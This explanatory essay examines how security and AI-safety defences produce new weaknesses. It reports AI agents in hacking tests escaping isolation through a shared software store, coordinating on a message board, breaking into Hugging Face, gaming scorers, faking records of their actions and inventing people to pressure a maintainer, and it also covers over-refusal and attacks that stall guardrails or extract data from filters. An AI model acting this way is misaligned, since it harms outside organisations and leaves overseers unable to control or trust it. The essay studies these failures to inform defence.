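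We don't know whether interception systems do more good than harm. US courts authorise roughly 2,000 wiretaps a year in criminal cases, and some help to convict dangerous people, but nobody has published a comparison of this benefit with the damage from Salt Typhoon. Better security could reduce the harm without losing the benefit. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges phone companies to secure their whole networks. It withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that it had misread the law and that voluntary commitments worked better. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, replied that the attack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix security weaknesses.

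In December 2024 a senior CISA official advised Americans to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and receiver have the keys. This protects message content even if intruders control the phone network. It also keeps the content from police with a warrant, which is why the FBI has long asked for ways around it.

### What security proofs leave out

The attackers in these TLS, smart-card and wiretap cases used information or access that the underlying mathematics did not cover, without breaking the mathematics itself.

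A security proof in cryptography has the form "if this mathematical problem is hard, then no attacker with these powers can learn the secret". The powers are part of a model, a simplified description of the system. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that adding a tag and then encrypting with CBC, as TLS did, is secure. His model had no padding, so it did not cover attackers who learn from padding errors. Vaudenay published his attack the following year. It used those errors, so Krawczyk's proof was still correct.

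A model that describes a cipher only by its inputs and outputs leaves out timing, so it cannot rule out timing attacks such as Lucky Thirteen. A model that assumes every calculation is correct does not cover safe-error attacks, which rely on deliberately caused faults. Proofs also usually assume that only the intended people can read the decrypted message, but CALEA requires phone companies to give law enforcement access. A proof about the cipher cannot show whether those companies will install their security patches.

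Effort spent on the mathematics may therefore do nothing for the system as a whole. AES has 16-byte blocks whatever the length of its key, so Vaudenay's attack takes at most 4,096 attempts per block with either a 128-bit or a 256-bit key. The longer key makes a brute-force search harder, but an attacker who can use Vaudenay's method doesn't need to find the key.

Researchers have tried to include more of the real system in their models. They write programs whose running time should not depend on the secret, and for some programs they have proved this. These proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware. Modern processors change speed according to how much power they draw, which depends on the data they are processing. Hertzbleed, an attack published in June 2022, used this to extract SIKE keys from programs designed to take constant time, about six weeks before Castryck and Decru broke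 SIKE itself.

Side channels, which are leaks through a system's behaviour such as its timing, also affect the new standards. In late 2023 researchers found that several programs for Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM, took a variable amount of time to divide secret numbers. On some small processors, attackers could use this variation to recover a key within minutes or hours. Developers could fix the programs without changing the mathematics, but they had to find and patch each one separately.

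## Do defences for AI models make other weaknesses worse?

An AI model may leak its training data, treat groups of people unequally, help with crimes or misread a slightly altered image. Developers usually build a separate defence against each weakness and check whether that weakness has shrunk. Some researchers have also measured how these defences affect the other weaknesses. In the largest count so far, defences made another weakness worse in half of the comparisons and better in about a quarter. That count covers fairly small models and excludes the filters that companies put around models, which have their own side effects.

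### Adversarial training and memorised data

An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to classify the changed image correctly.

A defence against one weakness can make membership inference easier. Membership inference is working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

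Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal measured the effect in 2019 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. Their attacker guessed whether a photograph had been in the training set, and random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right about 57% of the time against an ordinary model and about 75% against one defended by adversarial training. Across all their tests, the defence increased the attacker's advantage over chance by up to 4.5 times. But the defence also worked as intended. The ordinary model got almost every altered photograph wrong, while the defended model got about 47% of altered new photographs right.

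The defended model did much better on altered versions of its own training photographs, with about 96% accuracy. Adversarial training fits the model closely to the area around each training example, and much of that fit does not carry over to new examples. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph slightly and take a correct answer as a sign that the original was in the training set.

In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) trace this and many other side effects to overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits if it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation is measured for a single record, as the chance that a model trained on the record gets it right minus the chance that a model trained without it does. If a model labels a blurred photograph of a cat correctly 95% of the time when trained on that photograph and 30% of the time when trained without it, the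 memorisation score is 0.65.

Duddu and colleagues then list what each defence does to the factors behind overfitting and memorisation, and how each factor affects each attack. For adversarial training and membership inference, the list includes these:

| Effect of adversarial training | Membership inference becomes |
|---|---|
| Larger gap between accuracy on training data and on new data | Easier |
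| Model behaves more differently on records it trained on | Easier |
| Model needs more parameters | Easier |
| Training records lie further from the boundary between classes | Harder |
| Model relies more on features that stay reliable when conditions change | Harder |

The effects oppose each other, so experiments are needed to determine which is stronger. The framework is more useful for choosing what to test. Duddu and colleagues used it to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

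It also suggests the reverse, that a privacy defence can make a model easier to fool. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. That makes membership inference harder, but it also leaves the training records closer to the boundary between classes, so a smaller change to an image is enough to cause a wrong answer.

Two of the same researchers later helped to build a software library for testing such interactions, described by Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) in *AMULET*. Their results temper the older ones, because several of the feared side effects were small or absent. A well-trained classifier of celebrity faces was not vulnerable to membership inference, so they had to overfit a model on purpose to reproduce the attack. Adversarial training raised an attacker's accuracy at guessing people's race or sex from a model of census records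 by only about 2 percentage points. With photographs of faces, the results were too inconsistent to show whether it helped the attacker. When an attacker copied a model by training another on its answers, adversarial training often produced a closer copy, but on the harder datasets the original had become less accurate.

Differential privacy had one clearly good side effect. In a poisoning attack, which it was not designed to stop, somebody slips bad records into the training data. Waheed and colleagues poisoned some of the 67,349 film-review excerpts they used to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Their aim was to plant a backdoor that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain signal appears. They then tested how often the backdoor worked with and without differential privacy. A lower privacy budget, written ε, means more noise and stronger privacy.

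| Poisoned records | No defence | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Differential privacy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | Almost 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so a few dozen poisoned records have almost no effect. It doesn't limit the combined influence of thousands of similar records. The method would therefore look like an excellent defence against backdoors if tested with only 67 poisoned records, but useless if tested with only 3,367. The stronger privacy setting also reduced the model's accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

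### What a filter's refusals reveal

Smart cards can leak their keys by withholding wrong answers. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that filters around an AI model can leak data in much the same way. Their targets included GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that sometimes reproduced code from its training data word for word. GitHub gave users a setting that blocked suggestions matching this data.

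With a perfect filter of this kind, anything the assistant outputs cannot have been in its training data. An outsider can use that to test a particular piece of code:

1. Turn the filter off, give the assistant the beginning of the code and see whether it produces the real continuation.
2. If it does, turn the filter on and ask again.
3. If the continuation is the same, the code was not in the training data. If it has changed, the filter blocked it, so the code was there.

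Debenedetti and colleagues applied this test to dated changes to tqdm, a popular open-source project. Copilot could produce the code for changes made after October 2021 with the filter on, so GitHub had probably last collected its training data that month. OpenAI's other models of the time had the same cutoff. Some earlier changes gave misleading results, partly because the filter seemed to block near matches as well as exact ones.

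Revealing a cutoff date is harmless, and this code was already public, but a simulated version of the attack had more serious results. The researchers built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the text it blocked. They had not trained the models on those keys, so only the filter could leak them. By checking which outputs the filter refused, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. A company could probably notice that many queries from one customer, but an attacker might spread them over many accounts.

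Removing duplicates from training data can have a similar effect. Developers do it because models are much more likely to memorise text or images that appear many times. Some methods delete every copy of a duplicated item. An attacker who can add material to the training set can then test whether it already contains a particular image by inserting a copy with the wrong label. If the finished model shows no sign of having learned the wrong label, the copy was deleted, so the original must have been in the data.

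When the developer deleted all copies, this attack identified 98% of the images that had been in the data, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of those that had not. When the developer did not remove duplicates, the best earlier attack that also planted images found 6.3% at the same error rate. When the developer kept one copy of each exact duplicate, the new attack found 41%, because the planted copy sometimes survived instead of the original.

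The same step can also break a mathematical privacy guarantee. With differential privacy at ε = 1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance for failure. The proof assumes that one record in the collected data is one record in training. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image, which the software would treat as duplicates of the original but not of each other. The software therefore removed all 256 if the original was present and kept them all if it was absent. The calculated ε was 1, but the real value was at least 7.5, which allows a factor of about 1,800. As with the encryption proofs that left out padding, the mathematics was correct but left out part of the system.

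Some filters can reveal what other users have submitted. One proposed defence stores every user's queries and rejects any that resemble an earlier one, in order to catch an attacker who tries many slightly different images from several accounts. Anyone can submit an image and learn from a rejection that somebody else has already sent it. In a test with 2,000 images, half of them submitted earlier by simulated users, this worked every time. Checking each account separately would stop the leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by opening more accounts.

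Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to remove duplicates from training data. An ordinary attacker can extract memorised text from a model trained on repeated data, whereas the new attack usually requires planting material before training starts. The filter on memorised text is harder to judge. It stops accidental copying for every user, but removing secrets from the training data is safer than listing them in a filter.

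### Making a guard block or stall

Many companies add a guardrail, a separate program that checks requests, answers or actions and blocks the unsafe ones. Attackers usually try to get something harmful past it, but they can also make it block harmless things.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail from Meta. Adding a short, apparently innocent piece of text to users' requests made the guardrail block over 97% of them. They also made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of ordinary requests by retraining it on only 20 bad examples. Both attacks need privileged access, either to the software that sends a user's requests or to the data for retraining. An attacker with such access could often do worse, but a false alarm may be harder to trace than a crash because the victim sees only an ordinary refusal.

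Guardrails for AI agents are more exposed. An agent carries out tasks by reading web pages and files, running code and using other software. Its guardrail may be a language model that reasons about each proposed action before allowing it, so the guardrail reads whatever the agent reads, including text by strangers.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that kept such guardrails reasoning for far longer than normal. On eight AI models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, the guardrail used 13 to 63 times as many tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure and price a model's work. Six older methods of wasting a model's time raised token use by at most 20%. In tests with complete agents, the longest delays were 18 times the normal time for an agent operating a desktop computer, 36 times for a coding agent, 131 times for a web agent and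 148 times for a group of agents working together. At 148 times, a check that normally took two seconds would take about five minutes. If several agents share one guardrail, one document containing the planted text can delay them all.

The obvious remedy is to limit how long the guardrail may reason, but the developer must then decide what the agent does when the guardrail reaches that limit. If the agent goes ahead, an attacker can get an unsafe action approved by keeping the guardrail reasoning until it reaches the limit. If the agent stops, the attacker can still block legitimate work. Using a more capable model as the guardrail did not reliably help either, and sometimes made delays even longer. Research on defences is at an early stage. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence for agents that attackers trick into wasting resources, and notes that a systematic defence had been lacking.

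These results do not show that agents would be safer without guardrails. Someone who can plant text in a document can also plant harmful instructions for the agent, which the guardrail is meant to catch. A stalled agent usually does less damage than one that deletes files or sends out passwords. That comparison changes when delay is itself dangerous, for example when the agent is responding to a cyberattack.

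Training a model against its own monitor can make the monitor less useful, because the model can learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

### Refusing harmless requests

Guardrails and safety training also make AI systems refuse some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. A model that has learned to avoid violence may decline to explain how to "kill" a computer process. XSTest, a 2023 test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe questions of this kind. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of them outright.

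More recent defences can be much more precise. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a pair of filters for its Claude model cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to computing costs. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would wrongly refuse up to 380,000 more of them. The harm is usually a wasted minute, but may be greater for a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer studying an attack.

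A model that refused everything would pass any test that counts only harmful answers, so a fair test of a defence also has to include harmless questions to detect over-refusal.

### How often defences raise other risks

The examples above show that side effects are possible. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, tried to measure how common they are. They compared 32 defended language models with the same models before the defence. They trained 18 of the defended models themselves, applying six methods to three base models, and other researchers had released the remaining 14. Each defence targeted safety, fairness or privacy.

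The researchers measured nine risks, three in each of these areas. The risks included how often a model helped with illegal acts, agreed with stereotypes or gave away real email addresses from its training data. For each defended model, they looked at the six risks outside the area that the defence targeted. This gave 192 comparisons, but they left out 26 where the original risk was so close to zero that a trivial change could look like a huge percentage. They ran each remaining comparison five times and used a standard statistical test to separate real changes from random variation in the models' answers.

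In 128 of the 166 comparisons, or 77.1%, the defence significantly changed a risk it did not target. The risk rose in 83 cases and fell in 45. If defences had no side effects, about 8 cases would have appeared significant by chance.

The results differed greatly by type of defence. These are the significant changes among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained themselves:

| Purpose of the defence | Safety risks | Fairness risks | Privacy risks |
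|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Not counted | 2 rose, 8 fell | 7 rose, 9 fell |
| Fairness | 8 rose, 6 fell | Not counted | 14 rose, 2 fell |
| Privacy | 6 rose, 6 fell | 5 rose, 6 fell | Not counted |

Safety defences reduced other risks in 17 cases and increased them in 9. Fairness defences increased other risks more often than they reduced them, by 22 cases to 8, mostly because they weakened privacy. Privacy defences increased and reduced other risks almost equally often.

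The good result for safety defences may be partly due to how the tests are scored. Models score better on several of the fairness and privacy tests when they refuse to answer, so a model that has learned to refuse more will improve on them. Measuring over-refusal would reveal the downside, but this study counts it as a safety risk, so the table leaves it out for safety defences. Among the 12 fairness and privacy defences in the table, over-refusal rose in six models and fell in six.

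Of the 14 models released by other researchers, nine had fairness or privacy defences, and over-refusal rose in eight of those nine. The 14 models had 41 significant increases in other risks and only 8 reductions, compared with 42 and 37 for the models that Meng and colleagues trained. Meng and colleagues kept only models that reduced the target risk about as much as the original research reported, and none lost more than 2.4 percentage points on a test of general knowledge. Some of the released models may have been trained less carefully, but they also differ in size and defences, so it is hard to say what explains the gap. The claim that most side effects are harmful rests mainly on the 14 released models.

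The changes also varied widely in size, with some above 200% and one significant increase of only 2.3%. In one of the clearer cases, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters failed to refuse 37% of requests for help with illegal acts before a method for making models forget private data was applied to it, and 50% afterwards.

Any retraining can disturb a model, so the researchers checked four of the increases in risk by training the same base models on school mathematics for a similar number of steps. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, but only by about a third as much as with the defence. Retraining itself therefore explains part of the damage in some cases, and the defence seems to explain the rest.

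A shallow test, such as one that asks only direct questions, can miss the side effect. After safety training, one version of the Mistral model was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information. But it leaked 60% more than before when researchers tried to extract email addresses from its training data.

A defence's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another. The same safety method made the 1-billion-parameter Llama 28% worse at judging whether a situation violates someone's privacy, but made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 9% better. All the models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, and automatic programs scored most of the answers. The five runs repeated the questions but not the training, so a second model trained in the same way might have different side effects.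 The count also treats a slightly worse score on a stereotype test as equal to a large leak of personal data. It shows that side effects are common in models of this kind, but not whether the defences did more harm than good.

*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) also found that, among larger models, those better at recognising harmful content tended to be more vulnerable to one particular attack.

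Most of this research tests one defence at a time, but a commercial product may combine many. With 35 defences there are 595 possible pairs, not counting larger groups. *Landseer* (2026) describes a tool for testing combinations and reports results for 35 techniques in about 700 combinations. The tests reproduced known conflicts and revealed new ones. Alignment techniques that fail in the same conditions are a separate problem, since they may do so without interfering with each other.

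### A partial remedy

To find out why the side effects occur, Meng and colleagues changed the activity of selected neurons, the small computing units in a language model, in some of the models and measured how the risks changed. More activity in some neurons reduced the risk the defence was aimed at but increased another. In five cases where a defence had made another risk worse, resetting these neurons to their activity before the defence reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase in a simplified measure of that risk.

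They then tried to prevent the damage during training by freezing the connections of these neurons at their original values and training the rest of the model until it met the same target for the defence. This required freezing only 52 to 165 neurons per model. In the five cases they tried, freezing removed between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in risk, where more than 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the defence. In the model whose rate of failing to refuse illegal requests had risen from 37% to 50%, freezing brought the rate down to 42%. The models lost hardly any general knowledge.

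The method is promising but narrow. The researchers chose the five cases and had to find the relevant neurons separately for each combination of model, defence and side effect, so a developer must know which risk has risen before using the method. Freezing neurons to protect privacy might also make a third risk worse, such as bias. The method cannot fix a filter that leaks data or a guardrail that stalls, because those faults lie outside the model.

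## Can safety testing itself cause harm?

AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before release to learn which protections each model needs. Testers often switch off a model's usual filters to see everything it can do. In 2026 several of these tests harmed outsiders. In the worst case, hundreds of AI agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The testers had created conditions that ordinary use would have avoided, as at Chernobyl, where operators ran a safety test with the reactor in an unusually dangerous state.

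### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent is told about a flaw in a real program and has to use it to break into a copy of that program. The agent proves that it got in by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block hacking. The agents also ran without the standard instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI's products have.

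OpenAI instead relied on isolating each agent in a separate environment with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store that ran on a program called Artifactory. The store was also a safeguard, because it meant agents didn't have to contact public sites directly. But all the agents shared it, and it had flaws nobody knew about. Agents used it to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's incident report, the store was their main way out of the isolated environments.

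METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by some of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

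Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. METR read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks with no solution. Within hours they had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking in. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They were looking on Hugging Face for records that would show them how to fool this check.

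OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have scored full marks by submitting the calculated flag, so it didn't need the attack even to cheat.

METR's finding about motive is less certain than its count of agents. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% seemed to be mainly seeking the scorer and about 30% solutions or other agents' records. But GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, the two motives overlap, and METR's investigators had no time to check the results carefully. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from the removals the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

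### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The first came on 8 May, when an agent in training tried to break out through the software store. Its task was to complete a spreadsheet, which it couldn't do without files from the internet. By 26 May some agents had got online, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed.

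On 27 June a monitoring tool caught agents in an ExploitGym run scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, fixed the known flaws and let the tests resume on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were online again through another flaw.

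The managers responsible for security incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

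The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to the disclosure quoted by Willison (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the environment was actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular. BTW Media reports that one model published a malicious software package, and another scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into an application and later stopped.

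The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a fourth case, from January, that Anthropic didn't find until August. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how thoroughly developers search their records.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people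 being alert.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Supposedly isolated agents shared a software store | Environment left online by mistake | Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Incentive | Pass tasks that were sometimes impossible, and satisfy an imagined check | Capture a flag | Solve a hard challenge, with no explicit ban on deceiving people |
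| How the testers found out | Alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended | Later review of records | Alert on 28 July, three days after the first action |

### Did the tests create the danger or reveal it?

The strongest evidence that testing created the danger comes from adding the missing protections. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its products use, and found that attempts to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer. METR did not study the question, but it also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

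Impossible tasks made things worse. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test also ran a huge number of agents at once, some for days, which gave them the chance to divide up the work. In Anthropic's incidents, a model that attacked a real company after its tester told it that everything was simulated had been partly misled.

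Other facts suggest that the danger already existed. The first attempts to break out happened in May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available, which may explain how quickly its agents rebuilt both in July. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but attacked it anyway, while at least one refused for that reason.

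AISI ran the models under broadly similar conditions, so their results can be compared. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If the set-up alone caused these actions, the models should have behaved more alike. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the actions either, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. But the numbers are small, and the other models may have misbehaved less only because they were less capable.

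One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". That seems right about the models, but it doesn't excuse the test. The models' tendency to break rules came from training, but Hugging Face would very probably not have been attacked if OpenAI had not run the test. The attack therefore counts as a new failure caused by a safeguard.

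The attack was also unnecessary for learning about the danger. An attempt to escape from a well-sealed environment reveals the same tendency without a victim, and OpenAI had evidence of such attempts by May. But the attack did show how well hundreds of agents could work together, which would have been harder to learn from a few failed escapes.

### What the testers changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the software store from the environment where its agents work. It now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also extending automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

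OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation did not cover this claim, and it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. The rule about pausing may matter more than the extra alarms, because an alarm went off in June and the staff let the test continue.

Monitoring models' reasoning also works only while they write down what they are doing. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained faked records of the agent's actions, mostly small trials, but the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. That could change if developers penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

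AISI will no longer allow internet access by default in these challenges, so its testers will have to justify it each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

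Some of these changes make tests less informative. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and an agent restricted to a few approved sites may look less capable than it is. Removing every task that no model has solved would give models much less reason to cheat, but those are the hardest tasks, which show when models cross a new threshold. Tests with the filters on would measure how well the filters work but reveal little about what the model could do if someone got past them. Stronger isolation has the fewest drawbacks of this kind, though it costs money and slows research.

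### When models learn to pass

A test can also do harm slowly, even if nothing escapes. Developers who repeatedly use the same test to choose between models will favour those that pass, whether they are safe or have faults that the test misses.

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman of Anthropic proposes that developers check a model for signs of bad goals in several independent ways and, if they find any, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. He concedes that each new attempt creates another chance that a model with well-hidden faults will pass the checks.

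Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Sixty are safe, 36 have a fault that the test detects, and 4 have a fault that it misses. If the developer discards the models that fail, 64 remain and 4 of them, about 6%, are faulty. Now suppose the developer instead retrains the 36 failures until they pass. Training repairs 24 of them, but the other 12 learn to behave well only during the test. All 100 models now pass, including 16 faulty ones that the test cannot detect. The number of faulty models has fallen from 40 to 16, but a model that passes is about two and a half times as likely to be faulty as it was when the developer discarded the failures.

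Something like this happened while OpenAI trained the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by observing how it responded to inputs. The agent found a way to copy the program instead, and the automatic scorer rewarded it. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits computer systems both became more common as training went on. These were training exercises, not safety tests, but a safety test can have the same effect if developers use it to decide which models to keep. The effect is weaker if they repeat the test only a few times.

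Developers can limit the problem by holding back some tests and using them only on the finished model. If the model fails one and the developer retrains it and repeats the test, that test has become part of the selection, and the developer needs a new one.

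## How much more effort does each further software flaw take to find?

When tests stop finding new flaws, a developer can design different tests or run more of the same kind. The effect of running more is best measured in ordinary software, because computers can repeat some tests millions of times and record every flaw they find.

The usual method is fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs and noting which ones make it crash. To test an image viewer, for example, a fuzzer might change a few bytes of a valid picture at random and open the result in the viewer, repeating this thousands of times a second. If an altered picture makes the viewer run code it had not run before, many fuzzers keep that picture and alter it further. A crash often points to a memory error that an attacker could exploit. By 2020 Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs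 in its Chrome browser by fuzzing.

### Twice the machines for one more flaw

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They concluded that finding the same flaws in half the time takes twice as many machines. But each additional flaw found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed, and they suggest that this number might double. If it does double, a defender who uses 100 machines today would need 200 for the next flaw, 400 for the one after that and about 100,000 for the tenth.

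Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by recording when a fuzzer made each discovery and dividing those times by the number of machines. A six-hour run therefore stood for eight machines working for 45 minutes. Dividing every time by 512 makes every discovery 512 times faster, so the result about speed is true by definition. But the result about further flaws is empirical, because it depends on how quickly the rate of new discoveries fell during the runs.

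The simulation also assumes that all the machines share what they learn instantly and without overhead. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers side by side without sharing, the group did little better than 32 fuzzers that ignored what their inputs had revealed about the program. Finding the next flaw therefore probably takes more effort than it does in the simulation.

The evidence on actual vulnerabilities is fairly thin and comes mainly from 25 programs, each with one known vulnerability for the fuzzer to find. With 32 times as many machines, the fuzzer found about four more vulnerabilities in eight minutes. This measures how much flaws differ in difficulty between programs, which is not quite the same as measuring what happens as a fuzzer uses up the flaws in a single program. Within single programs, Böhme and Falk measured how much of the code the inputs had reached, and mostly found the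 same pattern or a worse one. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code than eight did. The exception was libxml2, a library for reading documents, where progress suddenly sped up partway. They extended that run to three months and found two phases of steady progress, each following the same kind of curve.

### Why the next flaw costs so much

A small example reproduces the pattern. Suppose a random input triggers a program's first flaw with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, its third with probability 1/8, and so on. If an input triggers a flaw with probability p, n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so a tester finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

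| Flaw | Chance per input | Found after 1,024 inputs | Found after 2,048 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 1 in 256 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 9th | 1 in 512 | 86% | 98% |
| 10th | 1 in 1,024 | 63% | 86% |
| 11th | 1 in 2,048 | 39% | 63% |
| 12th | 1 in 4,096 | 22% | 39% |
| 13th | 1 in 8,192 | 12% | 22% |

Doubling the number of inputs moves every percentage down one row. The tester has almost certainly found the common flaws and almost certainly missed the very rare ones, and each doubling moves the boundary between them by one flaw. The expected number of flaws found, which is the sum of the chances for all the flaws, is 10.3 after 1,024 inputs, 11.3 after 2,048 and 20.3 after about a million.

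The table also shows why finding a particular flaw again takes little effort. Doubling the inputs nearly doubles the chance of hitting the 13th flaw, from 12% to 22%.

Each doubling of effort would find more flaws in a program that has more of them. Böhme and Falk simulated a program with 1,000 flaws spread over a similar range of probabilities, and each doubling found about 30, although each takes as much work as all the previous work put together.

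Other probability distributions give different curves. If each flaw were ten times as rare as the one before, each would take ten times as many inputs to find as the one before. If the chance of hitting the kth flaw were proportional to 1/k², the number found would grow with the square root of the inputs, so four times the inputs would find twice as many flaws. If all flaws were equally hard to hit, the number found would grow almost in proportion to the inputs until most had been found. Böhme and Falk inferred the halving pattern from the shape of their data, and some of their charts cover only three doublings, too few to rule out every alternative.

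### What a bigger budget buys an attacker

Suppose the defender in this example tries N inputs and fixes every flaw they reveal. An attacker who then tries A inputs with the same fuzzer can expect to find about log₂(1 + A/N) flaws that the defender missed.

| Attacker's inputs, compared with the defender's | Missed flaws the attacker can expect to find |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.014 |
| One tenth | 0.14 |
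| The same | 1 |
| Ten times | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 6.7 |

An attacker with 100 times the defender's budget can expect to find fewer than seven flaws. But an attacker with the same budget as the defender can still expect to find one, which may be enough for a break-in. The defender has to run ten times as many inputs as the attacker to reduce that expected number to 0.14.

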